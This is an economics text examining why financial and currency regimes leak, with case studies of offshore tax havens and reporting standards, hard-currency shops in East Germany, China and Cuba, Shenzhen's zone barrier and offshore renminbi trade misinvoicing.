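Most of the weakening of the ring-fence and the Volcker rule was a political choice. Parliament, Congress and the regulators changed the rules in public, mostly citing compliance costs, competitiveness and growth. They did not argue that banks were evading the rules anyway, and no surge in evasion preceded the changes, though one would expect a surge if leaks had forced them. Undetected evasion remains possible, particularly under the Volcker rule, because whether a trade is banned depends on the trader's intention.

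Growth still played some part. A threshold fixed in pounds covers more banks each year as deposits and prices rise, and each bank that approaches it has a new reason to ask for it to be raised. Goldman's decision to turn savers away showed ministers who wanted more competition in banking that the British threshold was limiting it.

Banks lobbied over the ring-fence more than they evaded it, probably in part because only a handful of groups fall under it. Supervisors know each of them well, and a bank that secretly moved deposits across the line would risk far more than it could gain. The heads of four large banks can also expect an answer when they write to the chancellor. Argentina's street dealers, by contrast, are numerous and hard to find, and they have no such access to ministers.

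## Offshore financial centres and the attempts to close them off

People who hide savings abroad from a tax authority are as scattered and hard to find as Argentina's street dealers. Most of them need a bank, though, and a bank has an address, a licence and a list of its customers. Until about 2010 rich countries made little use of this, because secrecy laws where the banks operated kept those lists from foreign tax officials.

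An offshore financial centre is a country or territory where banks, lawyers and fund managers do much of their business with people who live elsewhere. Switzerland developed this business from the 1920s, and centres such as Singapore, Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands followed. The business described here is for wealthy households, while London's dollar market, which also served non-residents, dealt mostly with companies, banks and central banks. Economists call a centre that offers foreigners low taxes and secrecy a tax haven.

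### How a foreign account hides its owner

Suppose a woman in Lyon owns $1 million of shares that pay her $40,000 a year, and France taxes this income at 30%. If she keeps the shares at a French bank, the bank reports the income and she pays $12,000. For decades, if she kept them at a Swiss bank, she owed the same tax, but the French authorities learned of the income only if she declared it or they already suspected her. By not declaring the income, she gained $12,000 a year, or 1.2% of the value of her shares, minus any extra fees the Swiss bank charged.

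She could add a shell company, which does no business and exists to own things. She controls a company registered in Panama, and that company opens the Swiss account. The bank is supposed to know who she is, but its records and the international statistics now show a Panamanian customer. Shell companies became more popular after 2005, when the European Union arranged for many havens to tax the interest that EU residents earned there. The tax did not apply to accounts in a company's name.

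Holding money abroad is legal as long as the owner declares it where the law requires. Some people do it to buy investments they can't get at home, and others to get around exchange controls or hide assets from a spouse or a creditor. *Who Owns the Wealth in Tax Havens* (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman, 2018) examined leaked and official records and found that the richest 0.1% of households owned about 80% of the offshore wealth in them. A fixed cost of going offshore would help explain this, although the very rich own a large share of most financial assets.

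### Wealth missing from the statistics

The economist Gabriel Zucman found a way to estimate this wealth from a mismatch in official figures, much as mirror statistics reveal smuggling. Suppose the woman in Lyon holds American shares in her Swiss account. The table shows what each country's statisticians record.

| Country | Foreign assets recorded | Foreign liabilities recorded | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
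| France | none | none | Statisticians survey French institutions, which don't hold the shares |
| Switzerland | none | none | The shares belong to a foreigner |
| United States | none | $1 million | A foreigner owns shares in American companies |

Every liability should be somebody's asset, so the two world totals should match, but recorded liabilities exceed recorded assets. In *The Missing Wealth of Nations*, Zucman (2012) used this gap and Swiss banking data to estimate that households held 8% of their financial wealth in tax havens. About three-quarters of that did not appear in the statistics.

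In dollars, the estimate was at least $6 trillion at the end of 2008. The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* used the same method and estimated $12 trillion at the end of 2022. Zucman helped to build up the Observatory, a research centre in Paris. Offshore wealth has stayed around 10% of world GDP since 2001, so it has grown about as fast as the world economy.

These totals depend on many corrections. China and the oil exporters of the Middle East don't report all the securities that their central banks and state funds own, so without an adjustment this public money would look like hidden private wealth. Faye, Godar and colleagues (2025), in *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001–2023*, also had to account for more than $1 trillion of shares in Irish investment funds that are listed as British-owned in Irish figures but are missing from British ones. They treat part of this as the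 ordinary savings of British residents. They assume that bank deposits, which the gap does not capture, make up 18% of offshore wealth in every year. The estimate leaves out property, art and gold.

The gap measures wealth that statisticians fail to record, some of which the owners may have declared. If the woman in Lyon reports her Swiss account and pays her tax, the $1 million can still be missing from the French statistics. Before 2010 this distinction hardly mattered, because owners declared so little of their offshore wealth. American investigations, Swiss tax data and leaked bank files all suggest that they hid about 90% or more of it from tax authorities.

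### Treaties on request

Governments first tried to bring this wealth back under their rules through treaties between pairs of countries. In April 2009, the G20 group of large economies threatened sanctions against any haven that did not sign at least 12 treaties for exchanging bank information. Within five days every haven had promised to comply, and by the end of the year they had signed more than 300. Almost a third of that year's treaties were between two havens and did nothing for the countries losing tax.

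Under these treaties, a haven gave information only on request. French officials had to name a taxpayer and show a well-documented suspicion, so they needed to know a good deal about an account before they could ask about it. Between 2006 and 2010, the United States made only 894 requests under its more than 80 treaties. In 2008, one Swiss bank admitted that it had more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Even if each request had concerned a different one of those clients, the requests would have covered less than 5% of them.

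Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy*, measured the effect on deposits. The BIS gave them confidential figures on how much the residents of each country held in each of 13 havens, for every quarter from late 2003 to mid-2011. They estimated

ln(deposits) = *α* + *β* × treaty + country-pair effect + quarter effect

where "treaty" is 1 once a country and a haven have an agreement and 0 before. The pair effect allows for lasting differences, such as a shared language between France and Switzerland. The quarter effect allows for events that hit every haven at once, such as the financial crisis. The estimate of *β* was −0.116, so a treaty reduced deposits by about 11%. If tax evaders owned half of the deposits, as other data suggest, they withdrew about 22% of theirs.

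Depositors do not seem to have brought most of that money home. Deposits across the 18 havens that report to the BIS stayed at about $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. They rose by 60% in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the international standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in each haven with which it had no treaty. In a secret recording from these years, the wealth manager of one of France's richest people suggested moving the $160 million held in two undeclared Swiss accounts to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France.

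The fall in deposits is better established than the move between havens. Treaties had no effect on deposits between banks, which play no part in personal tax evasion, so a general decline in the havens that signed is unlikely to explain the fall. But when Johannesen and Zucman controlled for every yearly change within each country and each haven, they could no longer detect the move between havens. Their data also did not cover shares and bonds, which make up about three-quarters of what foreigners keep in Swiss banks.

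The campaign also rewarded havens for doing the minimum. A haven came off the blacklist after signing 12 treaties, and each treaty it avoided could bring in customers from havens that had signed. Covering every pair would have taken about 11,000 treaties. Johannesen and Zucman concluded that a single agreement among many countries would work better.

### Automatic reports

The United States began to put the duty to report on banks instead. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which Congress passed in 2010 and which took effect in 2014, requires banks worldwide to report the accounts of American citizens. A bank that refuses faces a 30% tax on certain payments it receives from the United States. Few international banks could accept that, so the United States could enforce the law on banks in Zurich without Swiss inspectors.

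In the same year, the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the G20 agreed on a wider system, the Common Reporting Standard. Under it, a Swiss bank has to find out where each customer is resident for tax. It reports the account balance, interest, dividends and proceeds from sales to the Swiss authorities, who send the details of French residents to France once a year, even if France doesn't suspect anybody. If the customer is a company that mainly holds investments, the bank is supposed to report the people who control it.

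Exchanges began in 2017, and most of the main havens joined. By 2019, nearly 100 countries were exchanging data on 84 million accounts holding €10 trillion, according to OECD figures in Tax Justice Network's *It's got to be automatic* (2020). Parrinello's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (2026) counts 125 participating tax administrations in 2025. The United States is the main country outside the system, relying instead on FATCA, which has weaker rules for identifying the people behind a company. Many poor countries are also outside, because a country must be able to collect and protect the data itself before it can receive any. Low-income countries have a greater need for the data, since their residents held 11% of their financial wealth offshore in 2023, against about 7% in richer countries, according to the Tax Observatory's *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (2026).

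Several studies found that the standard reduced deposits in tax havens, though the effect varied with how seriously each haven enforced it. *Lost in Information* (Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues, 2023) compared enforcement across countries and found that strong enforcement increased the return of money by up to 73%, while weak enforcement had no effect. However, total offshore wealth did not fall noticeably. Many owners seem to have left their money where it was and started paying tax on it.

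### How much evasion remains

The Observatory estimates that offshore tax evasion fell to about a third of its former level in less than ten years. The estimate relies on data from Denmark, where researchers could match reports from foreign banks with tax returns and records of bank transfers. If a Dane sends money to her own foreign account in two successive years, the account must have existed at the end of the first year, and the foreign bank should have reported it. The Danish authorities had received no report in about 30% of such cases, and the share was similar by value.

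The Observatory assumes that the same 30% of wealth goes unreported worldwide. It then makes different assumptions about how much tax people evade on the reported and unreported parts:

| Scenario | Unreported wealth that evades tax | Reported wealth that evades tax | Offshore wealth that evades tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 0% | 15% |
| Central | 90% | 0% | 27% |
| High | 100% | 10% | 37% |

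In the central scenario, for example, 90% of the unreported 30% is 27%. Even the high figure is far below the 90% or more of earlier years. Faye and colleagues cite a still lower estimate for Denmark itself, where owners may now hide only 17% of their foreign financial wealth.

Denmark may not be representative, because it has an efficient tax administration and Scandinavians hold offshore wealth worth only a few per cent of their GDP, compared with about 60% in the Gulf states and parts of Latin America. Boas, Collin and colleagues (2026), in *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy*, used totals from other countries and found that the reports covered between 38% and 93% of estimated offshore wealth in the countries with the most detailed data. If owners evade tax on 90% of what goes unreported, the untaxed share of offshore wealth would range from about 6% to 56%. Even at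 56%, evasion would have fallen, but by less than half.

Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, is more pessimistic. Its *State of Tax Justice 2025 Methodology* (2025) puts undeclared offshore wealth at about $13.6 trillion, almost as much as the $13.7 trillion that the Observatory estimates for all household wealth offshore at the end of 2021. The group treats the gap in the world's investment statistics as undeclared wealth, which would be right only if owners still declared almost nothing. That is hard to believe given the volume of bank reports. Oxfam's *Panama Papers 10 year anniversary Methodology note* (2026) puts untaxed wealth at $3.55 trillion in 2024, much closer to the Observatory's central scenario.

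The critics have a better case on enforcement. A haven gains no tax by checking whether its banks report French customers properly, and it may lose business. Maximum penalties for failing to comply with the standard range from $762 in one country to $2.5 billion in another. Enforcement is weakest for accounts held by companies. *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS* (Boas, Collin and colleagues, 2025) examines reports to 16 countries and finds that companies and other legal entities held only 3% of the accounts but 48% of the wealth. Tax authorities in Denmark and Britain could match only 60% of the investment-holding entities to their owners.

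### Where the money went instead

Some owners exchanged financial assets covered by the standard for property, which it does not cover. Parrinello reports that roughly $45 billion, or about 9% of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016, went into British property. An earlier estimate put the share going into property at around a quarter, so the amount is uncertain. Foreigners also owned $136 billion of property in Dubai in 2020, more than a quarter of the market by value. They had many reasons to buy there, including work, but Dubai had no public register of owners.

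Others changed the country they appeared to come from. Some governments sell citizenship for as little as $100,000, and a customer who shows a bank the new passport may get it to send its report to the wrong tax authority. This works best if the country that sold the passport has chosen not to receive reports. After countries began selling citizenship, deposits from them in haven banks rose by about 50%, an increase that the few residents of a small island are unlikely to explain.

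The standard also lets a bank leave the reporting to an investment fund or trust company that holds the account. Some clients control that firm, so they in effect report on themselves. Bomare and Collin (2025), in *When Bankers Become Informants*, studied leaked data from a bank on the Isle of Man. The bank did not have to report 81% of the wealth that residents of participating countries kept there, mostly because that duty fell on smaller firms. Some of those firms may have reported honestly, so 81% is not an estimate of evasion.

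Some deposits moved from havens to the United States after the standard began. The country already attracted much hidden wealth. When Argentina offered an amnesty in 2016, its residents disclosed foreign assets worth 21% of the country's GDP, and 45% of the disclosed foreign bank deposits were in the United States. The American government had forced other countries' banks to report to it but did not provide equivalent information in return.

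Crypto-assets such as bitcoin were outside the standard too. The OECD's new Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework applies the same method to them. Exchanges and other service providers must identify their customers and report transactions to the local tax authority, which passes the information to the customer's home country. As of January 2026, 76 countries had committed to the framework, and 26 had committed to a separate agreement on property. Parrinello expects both to be in use by 2028 if countries pass the necessary laws. The crypto framework relies on firms to report transactions, but a person who keeps the password to his own bitcoin and sells it directly to somebody else may not use one. The property agreement is looser, since governments will exchange only information they already have.

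### More wealth and less hiding

The amount of money in offshore centres roughly doubled between 2008 and 2022, while the amount hidden there probably fell. If owners concealed 90% of the $6 trillion held offshore in 2008, they hid $5.4 trillion. In the Observatory's central scenario, they hid about $3.2 trillion of the $12 trillion held there in 2022. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a regime must leak more as the value at stake grows. The tax incentive to hide money also remained, because governments still taxed investment income.

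The two campaigns used different methods against the same havens. In 2009, each haven could sign a dozen treaties and profit from its neighbours' compliance. Under the standard, most havens took on the same duty within about two years, so moving money from Jersey to Singapore no longer helped. The central banks that met in Basel in 1973 had wanted something similar for offshore dollars, but they had no penalty for members who stayed out. By the time of the standard, the G20 had threatened sanctions and the United States had shown that it could make foreign banks report. Prosecutions and leaks also frightened account holders in these years, so the standard may not explain the whole change, but the difference between havens that enforced it well and those that enforced it badly suggests that it explains a good part.

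Banks had made evasion inexpensive by spreading the cost of secrecy over thousands of customers. Once banks had to report those customers, a rule imposed on one bank stopped thousands of people from hiding money there. An owner who still wants to hide money has to pay more of the fixed cost alone. If hiding saves 1.2% of the balance a year, a $100,000 passport takes more than eight years to pay for itself on an account of $1 million, but only two months on one of $50 million. The remaining leak should therefore come mainly from very large fortunes, and it could grow again if those fortunes do.

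## Hard-currency shops and dual currencies in planned economies

Communist governments often for long periods banned ordinary citizens from owning foreign money, but several of them also ran shops that accepted only foreign money.

In a planned economy, officials decide what factories make and what most goods cost. Foreigners can't freely exchange the domestic currency, so they won't take it as payment. The government needs hard currency, money that sellers abroad accept, such as dollars or West German marks, to buy anything it can't make or barter for. *The Intershop Retail Chain* (Kleinhardt, 2016) puts East Germany's spending on goods such as coffee and tropical fruit at up to 700 million marks a year in hard currency.

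Tourists and relatives bring hard currency into the country, and a shop is a simple way to collect it. Suppose a state shop receives 1,000 tins of imported coffee. If it sells them for domestic money at a low official price, residents will quickly buy them all and the state will have no hard currency to import more. If it charges enough to make the stock last, the price will publicly reveal that the domestic currency is worth much less than the official exchange rate implies. A shop that takes only foreign money or special coupons avoids both problems. Its perimeter is the rule on who may hold that money. The regime leaks when other residents obtain the money, or when people start using it outside the shops.

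The Soviet Union let its own citizens into its hard-currency shops early on. The Torgsin shops first served foreigners, but in the early 1930s they also sold food to hungry citizens for gold and silver. The later Beriozka shops took certificates from Soviet citizens who had earned money abroad.

### East Germany's Intershops

The East German government founded the Intershop chain in December 1962. The first shops served Western travellers at railway stations, border crossings and motorway services, and within a few years the chain had several hundred branches. Many of the goods came from East German factories that made them for Western companies, so the state could earn West German marks from its own citizens' work.

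In 1974 the government let East Germans shop at Intershop too. Erich Honecker, the country's leader, defended the decision on television in 1977. He said the shops were "not a constant companion of socialism", but that about 9.5 million visitors came from capitalist countries each year with money in their pockets, and the shops kept that money in the country. Intershop's annual turnover passed one billion marks before the end of the decade, which was more than the bill for coffee and fruit, although some of it must have gone on buying stock.

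From April 1979, East Germans could no longer pay in West German marks at Intershops. If a woman's brother in Hamburg gave her 50 marks, she had to exchange them at the state bank for Forum cheques of the same value, which only Intershops accepted. The Berlin Wall's *Forum checks* says that foreigners could still pay in cash if they showed a passport, and that the government wanted to collect its citizens' Western money quickly. The state had the woman's marks as soon as she exchanged them, even if she spent the cheques months later. According to the text on the back of a cheque, reproduced in the coin and banknote catalogue Numista, the holder could not change it back or pass it on.

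The one-to-one rate applied only between West German marks and cheques. Citizens with no relatives in the West had to find someone willing to sell them West German marks, which cost several East German marks each on the unofficial market. Access to good coffee therefore depended less on a person's job than on having family in the West.

The government knew that this caused resentment. To avoid provoking people who had no Western money, it built the Intershops without display windows and banned photography inside, while the secret police watched the shops. Zatlin's *The Currency of Socialism* describes a petition from the 1980s in which a citizen, K., pointed out that the party had not kept its egalitarian promise of a society without money. The petition alarmed the party leadership, but the shops stayed open. They lost their purpose only in July 1990, when a currency union gave all East Germans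 the West German mark. Caldwell's (2008) review of the book lists the growing domestic use of Western currency among the monetary problems that contributed to the state's collapse.

### China's foreign exchange certificates

China introduced coupons because foreign money was already leaking into the domestic economy. In Guangdong, which borders Hong Kong, dealers sold Hong Kong dollars at twice the official rate, according to *China attempts tighter controls*, a news report from April 1980. The Bank of China's *Foreign Exchange Certificates Issued under Improved Forex Administration* describes how residents also bought scarce goods in shops meant for foreigners and resold them at a profit.

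From 1 April 1980, visitors had to change their money into foreign exchange certificates. One yuan in certificates was officially worth one yuan in renminbi, the ordinary currency. Visitors could spend certificates in hotels, duty-free shops and Friendship Stores, which were state shops for foreigners. Unlike holders of Forum cheques, departing visitors could change their certificates back into foreign money at the official rate.

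That right made the certificates valuable to illegal dealers. Liu (2008), in *Changing times*, gives enough figures to follow a deal in 1993:

1. A dealer pays a foreigner 130 yuan in renminbi for certificates with a face value of 100 yuan.
2. The dealer changes the certificates at the official rate of 5.8 yuan to the dollar and gets $17.24.
3. The dealer sells these dollars to a Chinese customer at the street rate of about 9 yuan and receives 155 yuan.

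The profit is 25 yuan, or 19%, before costs, and earning it carries a risk of prison. The foreigner also gains, because the renminbi buys more meals in an ordinary restaurant than the certificates would. The state loses $17.24 that it had collected at the airport.

Chinese residents also got certificates legally. Relatives abroad gave them as presents, and foreign companies paid some Chinese staff in them. Shops in parts of Guangdong began to list separate prices for the same item in Hong Kong dollars, certificates and renminbi, and customers often avoided using renminbi. The Bank of China blames inexperience and poor management in a few regions, and says the authorities improved matters after a two-month investigation.

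By the end of 1989, the bank had issued certificates worth 31 billion yuan. About 87% had come back to it, leaving about 4.1 billion yuan in circulation. This suggests that most of the flow went through the official crossing point, although a certificate could have changed hands illegally several times before returning. The state also bought dollars cheaply from visitors. In 1993 a visitor received certificates worth 580 yuan for $100, while a company selling $100 on the restricted "swap" market received about 870 yuan.

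According to an American professor quoted by Liu, China's foreign exchange certificates were worth at least 50% more than renminbi in 1986. In 1993 they were worth 30% more. China's trade grew a great deal in those years, so the premium did not rise with the value at stake. But as with black-market dollars, the premium alone doesn't show whether leakage grew or shrank.

The wider trade in foreign currency shows more clearly how size might matter. *China's Foreign Exchange Black Market and Exchange Flight* (Ding, 1998) describes Beijing dealers who worked in groups of six, including brokers, a cashier and a guard, while couriers flew the money to southern China to sell it for more. Such a team has to trade a lot of currency to cover its costs, as in the break-even model. But hotel workers, guides and taxi drivers supplied only a small part of the currency. Much more came from companies and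 remittances from abroad, so even a perfect barrier around the tourist shops would have left most of this market intact.

Ding concludes that inflation was the main influence on the black-market exchange rate between 1985 and 1994. That is plausible, but his regression doesn't test it because it assumes that the exchange rate moves one for one with prices. His account of 1989 suggests another influence. Students who feared that the government would stop them from going abroad rushed to buy dollars, and the premium rose sharply. It fell after the Ministry of Education said in July that they could still leave.

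The certificates caused resentment from the start. In September 1980 the Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily* printed a letter from a visiting American professor who compared the special shops to the privileges foreigners had under the unequal treaties of the 19th century. In 1986 a Hong Kong newspaper with close links to Beijing reported that the certificates would end on 1 November, according to The Press' *FEC abolition* (1986). The Bank of China kept issuing them for another seven years.

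The government finally stopped issuing certificates at the start of 1994, when it merged the official exchange rate with the swap rate. By then, only about a fifth of hard-currency transactions took place at the official rate. The black-market premium almost disappeared for at least two years. Street dealers began asking foreigners for dollars instead of certificates, because Chinese residents still had no official way to buy dollars. According to Liu, this trade declined after 1998, when the government let residents buy $2,000 for each private trip abroad. By 2007 they could buy $50,000 a year.

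### Cuba's two currencies

Cuba legalised the US dollar in 1993, after the collapse of the Soviet Union, its main trading partner. The state sold imported goods in shops officially called "foreign currency collection shops". In 1994 it added the convertible peso, worth one dollar inside Cuba. In November 2004 the shops stopped taking dollars, so customers had to change them into convertible pesos first. As with the Forum cheques, the state got the foreign money before the customer bought anything.

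Cubans could also buy convertible pesos at state exchange offices for about 25 ordinary pesos each, so the shops were open to anyone with enough money. But state companies treated the two currencies as equal in their accounts. A company that imported a $1,000 machine could record a cost of 1,000 pesos, while a household needed about 25,000 pesos to buy $1,000 worth of goods.

In January 2021 Cuba abolished the convertible peso and set a single rate of 24 ordinary pesos to the dollar. Dealers were already charging about 40, according to Infobae's *La economía cubana registra una contracción del 10.2%* (2026), so the unofficial premium was roughly 67%. The dollar's unofficial price passed 200 pesos in October 2022 and 400 in August 2025, according to Diario Libre's *El dólar escala a los 850 pesos en el mercado informal cubano* (2026). It reached 950 on 21 November 2026.

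The Cuban state had been moving back to sales in foreign currency since 2020. One method was a bank balance called MLC, from the Spanish for "freely convertible currency", which customers funded with foreign money and spent by card. In September 2026, one MLC dollar traded for 462 pesos and a cash dollar for 715, according to Diario Las Américas' *Dólar informal llega a 715 pesos y profundiza la pérdida salarial*. A dollar in a state bank was therefore worth about 65 cents in cash, probably because people could spend it only where the state allowed, whereas they could sell a banknote to anyone.

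The government then opened shops that took actual dollars. At least 85 were operating by May 2025, more than it had promised to allow, according to CiberCuba's *Tienda para millonarios* (2026). In September 2026 it let private businesses accept foreign cash from customers. ABC Color's *Pagos al exterior y en efectivo* (2026) reports that people and companies could also open foreign-currency accounts without the central bank's permission.

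### A kilo of milk powder at four exchange rates

A Cuban nurse on the average state wage earned 7,354 pesos a month in August 2026. A kilo of milk powder cost about $8 in foreign-currency shops that summer, according to CiberCuba's *Chuleta de cerdo a casi 130 dólares* (2026). The table converts this price at the exchange rates of 21 November, from Infobae's *El dólar registra un nuevo récord en Cuba* (2026).

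| Exchange rate | Pesos per dollar | Cost of the milk | Share of monthly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, state companies | 24 | 192 pesos | 3% |
| Official, some individuals and small firms | 120 | 960 pesos | 13% |
| Official, adjustable rate for individuals | 827 | 6,616 pesos | 90% |
| Unofficial | 950 | 7,600 pesos | 103% |

If the nurse could use the state companies' exchange rate, the milk would cost her less than a day's pay. If her bank has dollars to sell at 827 pesos, the milk costs most of her wage, and if she has to buy dollars from a street dealer, it costs more than her whole wage. A neighbour whose son sends $8 from Miami can buy the same milk without spending any pesos.

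If the neighbour decides to sell the $8 instead, a street dealer pays her 7,600 pesos, while the bank would pay 6,616 at the official rate of 827. Selling to the dealer earns her 984 pesos more and leaves the bank with fewer dollars to sell to the nurse. The central bank raised the adjustable rate from 662 pesos in mid-September to 827 in late November, but the unofficial price rose faster, and the gap more than tripled, from 38 pesos to 123.

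### Growth, inflation or revenue

East Germany offers some support for the argument that regimes leak as the value inside them grows. More visitors brought more West German marks, and some of these reached residents whom the government had kept out of the hard-currency shops. But the government chose to let those residents in, which gave people who had never wanted Western money a reason to get it. The growth in foreign money probably came before that decision.

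In Cuba the boundary between peso and dollar weakened while the economy shrank. According to independent estimates, output fell by 15% between 2020 and 2025 and was on course to fall by another 10% in 2026. Visitor numbers dropped from 2.4 million in 2023 to 0.6 million in 2026. The use of dollars spread even though less value was passing through the official channels. The falling peso explains this better than growth in value does, because wages and savings in pesos lost most of their purchasing power. US sanctions and an oil blockade worsened both the dollar shortage and the peso's fall.

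Inflation explains why people wanted foreign money, but the states' need for revenue better explains why governments opened more shops. Unlike a customs service, which loses money when smugglers succeed, the East German and Cuban governments earned hard currency each time a resident bought something in the shops. If they had closed the shops, they would have had to find that money elsewhere. By contrast, China's exporters earned about $86 billion in 1993, according to Ding's figures, so the government could give up the certificates without losing its main source of hard currency.

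Cuba expanded sales in foreign currency despite public anger. On 27 May 2026 a joint venture opened a shop there that sold Cuban products only for dollars, and people complained bitterly online. Less than four months later the government let private shops take foreign cash as well. The following week, the head of the central bank said on television that she wanted to restore the peso as a means of payment, according to Infobae's *El dólar informal en Cuba rompe la barrera de los 700 pesos* (2026).

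Cuba's dollar supermarkets also proved an unreliable source of revenue. Officials had presented them as a temporary way to raise hard currency. By June 2026, sanctions, power cuts and trouble importing goods had left many of them half empty, according to 14ymedio's *La lenta agonía de los supermercados en dólares*. The shops could collect dollars only if they had goods to sell, and the state needed dollars to restock them.

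## China's special economic zones and offshore renminbi

While China was issuing certificates to foreign visitors, it was also inviting foreign companies to build factories under rules that did not apply elsewhere in the country. In 1980 it set up four special economic zones on its south-east coast, the best known in Shenzhen, next to Hong Kong. Thirty years later it let its currency, the renminbi, trade in Hong Kong under looser rules than at home. In both cases the government wanted people, goods or money to cross the boundary, but only if officials could control the crossing.

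### Shenzhen's second border

The Shenzhen zone covered 327 square kilometres in the south of the municipality. *The Spatial Effects of Labor Mobility Restrictions* (Gu, Hu and Li, 2026) reports that companies there paid income tax of 15%, imported production materials duty-free, and paid less tax on reinvested profits. They also had more freedom over land, hiring and sending profits abroad. Companies a few kilometres north, in the same municipality, had none of these privileges.

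This gave smugglers a short route. A truck that entered the zone duty-free was worth more beyond its northern edge, where buyers otherwise had to pay the duty. In June 1982 the State Council, China's cabinet, approved an 84.6-kilometre barrier to stop the smuggling of duty-free materials, equipment and vehicles, according to China Banking News' *Borders Officially Abolished Around Shenzhen Special Economic Zone*. People called the barrier the second line, the first being the border with Hong Kong. The second line came into use only on 1 April 1986, according to Shenzhen Government's *Remembering the Shenzhen frontier permit?* (2022).

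Officials could also profit from such privileges. Before the island of Hainan became a special economic zone in 1988, it had special permission to import goods for local use. In 1984 and 1985, officials there imported tens of thousands of cars and resold many of them on the mainland.

Goods and workers crossed the second line under different rules. A factory in the Shenzhen zone could sell to the rest of China only with official approval and customs clearance. A worker from outside needed a letter from the factory and then a border pass from the county police, usually valid for less than a year. At the checkpoint, bus passengers got off, walked through an inspection hall and got back on. Foreign money was harder to stop, and shops in other parts of Guangdong accepted Hong Kong dollars despite the official certificates.

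The wall also made lawful business more expensive. Gu and colleagues divided the city into 500-metre squares and compared the number of new firms on either side of the wall, controlling for distance from it. More firms started just outside the wall than just inside, even though firms outside gave up the zone's privileges. The difference was much larger in labour-intensive industries, probably because firms outside could hire local people who had no border pass. This pattern applies to the area near the wall, since the busiest district was deep inside the zone.

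Gu and colleagues also found that fewer people commute between places on opposite sides of the wall. Their data come from 2024, so they show a lasting effect but not how many workers the checkpoints kept out in the 1990s.

### How the zones spread

The government opened 14 more coastal cities to foreign investors in 1984 and later allowed zones inland. By 2006 there were more than 1,500 zones in over 270 cities. IGC, a research centre on economic growth, cites World Bank estimates from 2007 that China's industrial parks produced about 22% of national output and 60% of exports.

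*The economic impact of Special Economic Zones* (Wang, 2013) used this gradual spread to measure the zones' effects, comparing changes in municipalities that got zones early with changes over the same years in those that got them later. *Do Place-Based Policies Work?* (Wang, 2019), a summary for policymakers, reports that a municipality's own zone raised foreign direct investment per person by 112% on average, while zones in neighbouring municipalities reduced it by 33%. Local officials therefore had a strong reason to ask for a zone.

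The exact effect is uncertain. An earlier version in Wang's thesis, *Essays on incentives and Chinese economic reform* (2010), estimated that investment rose 58% and that zones added 0.6 percentage points to productivity growth, compared with 1.6 points in the later summary. The government also put the first zones in places with better roads and ports, which might have attracted more investment anyway.

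*Economic Reforms and Industrial Policy in a Panel of Chinese Cities* partly deals with this problem. It covers 276 cities from 1988 to 2010 and finds that a national-level zone raised a city's output by about 20% but did not permanently raise its growth rate. The result also holds in inland provinces, where the government chose cities by administrative criteria rather than economic prospects.

Lu, Wang and Zhu (2019), in *Place-Based Policies, Creation, and Agglomeration Economies*, compared villages and counties inside and outside the zones that governments created between 2005 and 2008. After two years, the zones had 35% more employment and 49% more output. Most of the gain came from new firms, some of which might otherwise have opened elsewhere. Lu and colleagues still estimated a net benefit of $15.62 billion over three years, after subtracting the cost of the tax breaks.

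The Shenzhen wall lost most of its purpose as the rest of China adopted rules similar to the zone's. In 2008 a new law set a single national corporate income tax rate of 25% and began to phase out the zone's lower rates. Two years later the State Council extended the zone to the entire municipality, partly because it was awkward to govern one city under two legal regimes. The checkpoints stayed, and in 2013 people still passed through them 5 million times a day. Leng reports in *Bring down that wall* that work crews tore down the barrier about two years before it was formally abolished in January 2018.

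The government removed most of the wedge in the break-even model by giving outsiders the same terms. The zone's growth may have encouraged this, since other cities wanted the same success. But the government had also planned the zones as a trial of rules it might extend, so the end of the boundary doesn't show that smugglers had defeated it.

Zones in other countries have often done worse. Wang cites a World Bank count of about 3,000 zones in 135 countries in 2008 and notes that many failed, particularly in Africa. A zone can also fail with its boundary intact. If its factories import all their materials, export everything they make and have little contact with local firms, the rest of the country learns almost nothing from it. Wang found that even in China, later zones brought smaller benefits than earlier ones because companies could more easily move from one zone to another.

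### Two prices for one currency

Renminbi in a Hong Kong bank account are the same currency as renminbi in Shanghai, but their price in dollars can differ. Traders call the onshore currency CNY and the offshore currency CNH. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, sets a reference rate for CNY each day and lets the price move only within a band around it. The Hong Kong market, which opened in 2010, has no band.

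Traders would normally close a gap between the onshore and offshore exchange rates by buying renminbi where they are cheaper and selling them where they are more expensive, but China's capital controls prevent most people from moving money across the border to do this. American banks did not limit transfers to the Eurodollar market in this way, so a dollar in London could earn a different interest rate but was still worth a dollar in New York.

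Expectations can push the offshore (CNH) and onshore (CNY) prices of the renminbi apart. If investors abroad expect the renminbi to rise, they want more of it than Hong Kong's banks have, and CNH becomes more expensive than CNY. Over time, renminbi deposits in Hong Kong grow to meet the demand and the gap narrows, as Garber (2011) explained. If investors expect a fall, the process reverses.

A company with a partner in Hong Kong can use trade invoices to get around the controls. Liu, Sheng and Wang (2020), in *Faking Trade for Capital Control Evasion*, give an example in which a dollar costs 6.8 yuan on the mainland and 6.9 in Hong Kong. (The yuan is the unit of the renminbi.) For $1 million, it works like this:

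1. A mainland company overstates its imports from Hong Kong by $1 million. It shows the invoice to its bank, buys the dollars for 6.8 million yuan and sends them to its partner.
2. The partner sells the dollars in Hong Kong for 6.9 million yuan.
3. The mainland company overstates its exports to the partner, who sends the 6.9 million yuan back as payment.

The profit is 100,000 yuan, or about 1.5%, before costs and penalties. The company can then repeat the trade with the same money. If renminbi are worth more in Hong Kong, it can run the trade in the other direction.

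Liu and colleagues tested for this by comparing monthly Chinese and Hong Kong trade records. Tariffs rarely change from one month to the next, so they can't explain why the discrepancies rise and fall so often. The renminbi was usually worth more in Hong Kong until early 2014 and on the mainland from mid-2014. In both periods, the discrepancies were larger when the price gap was wider. In December 2015, a gap of 1% led to an estimated $7.2 billion of fake trade, or 15% of all recorded trade between the mainland and Hong Kong that month.

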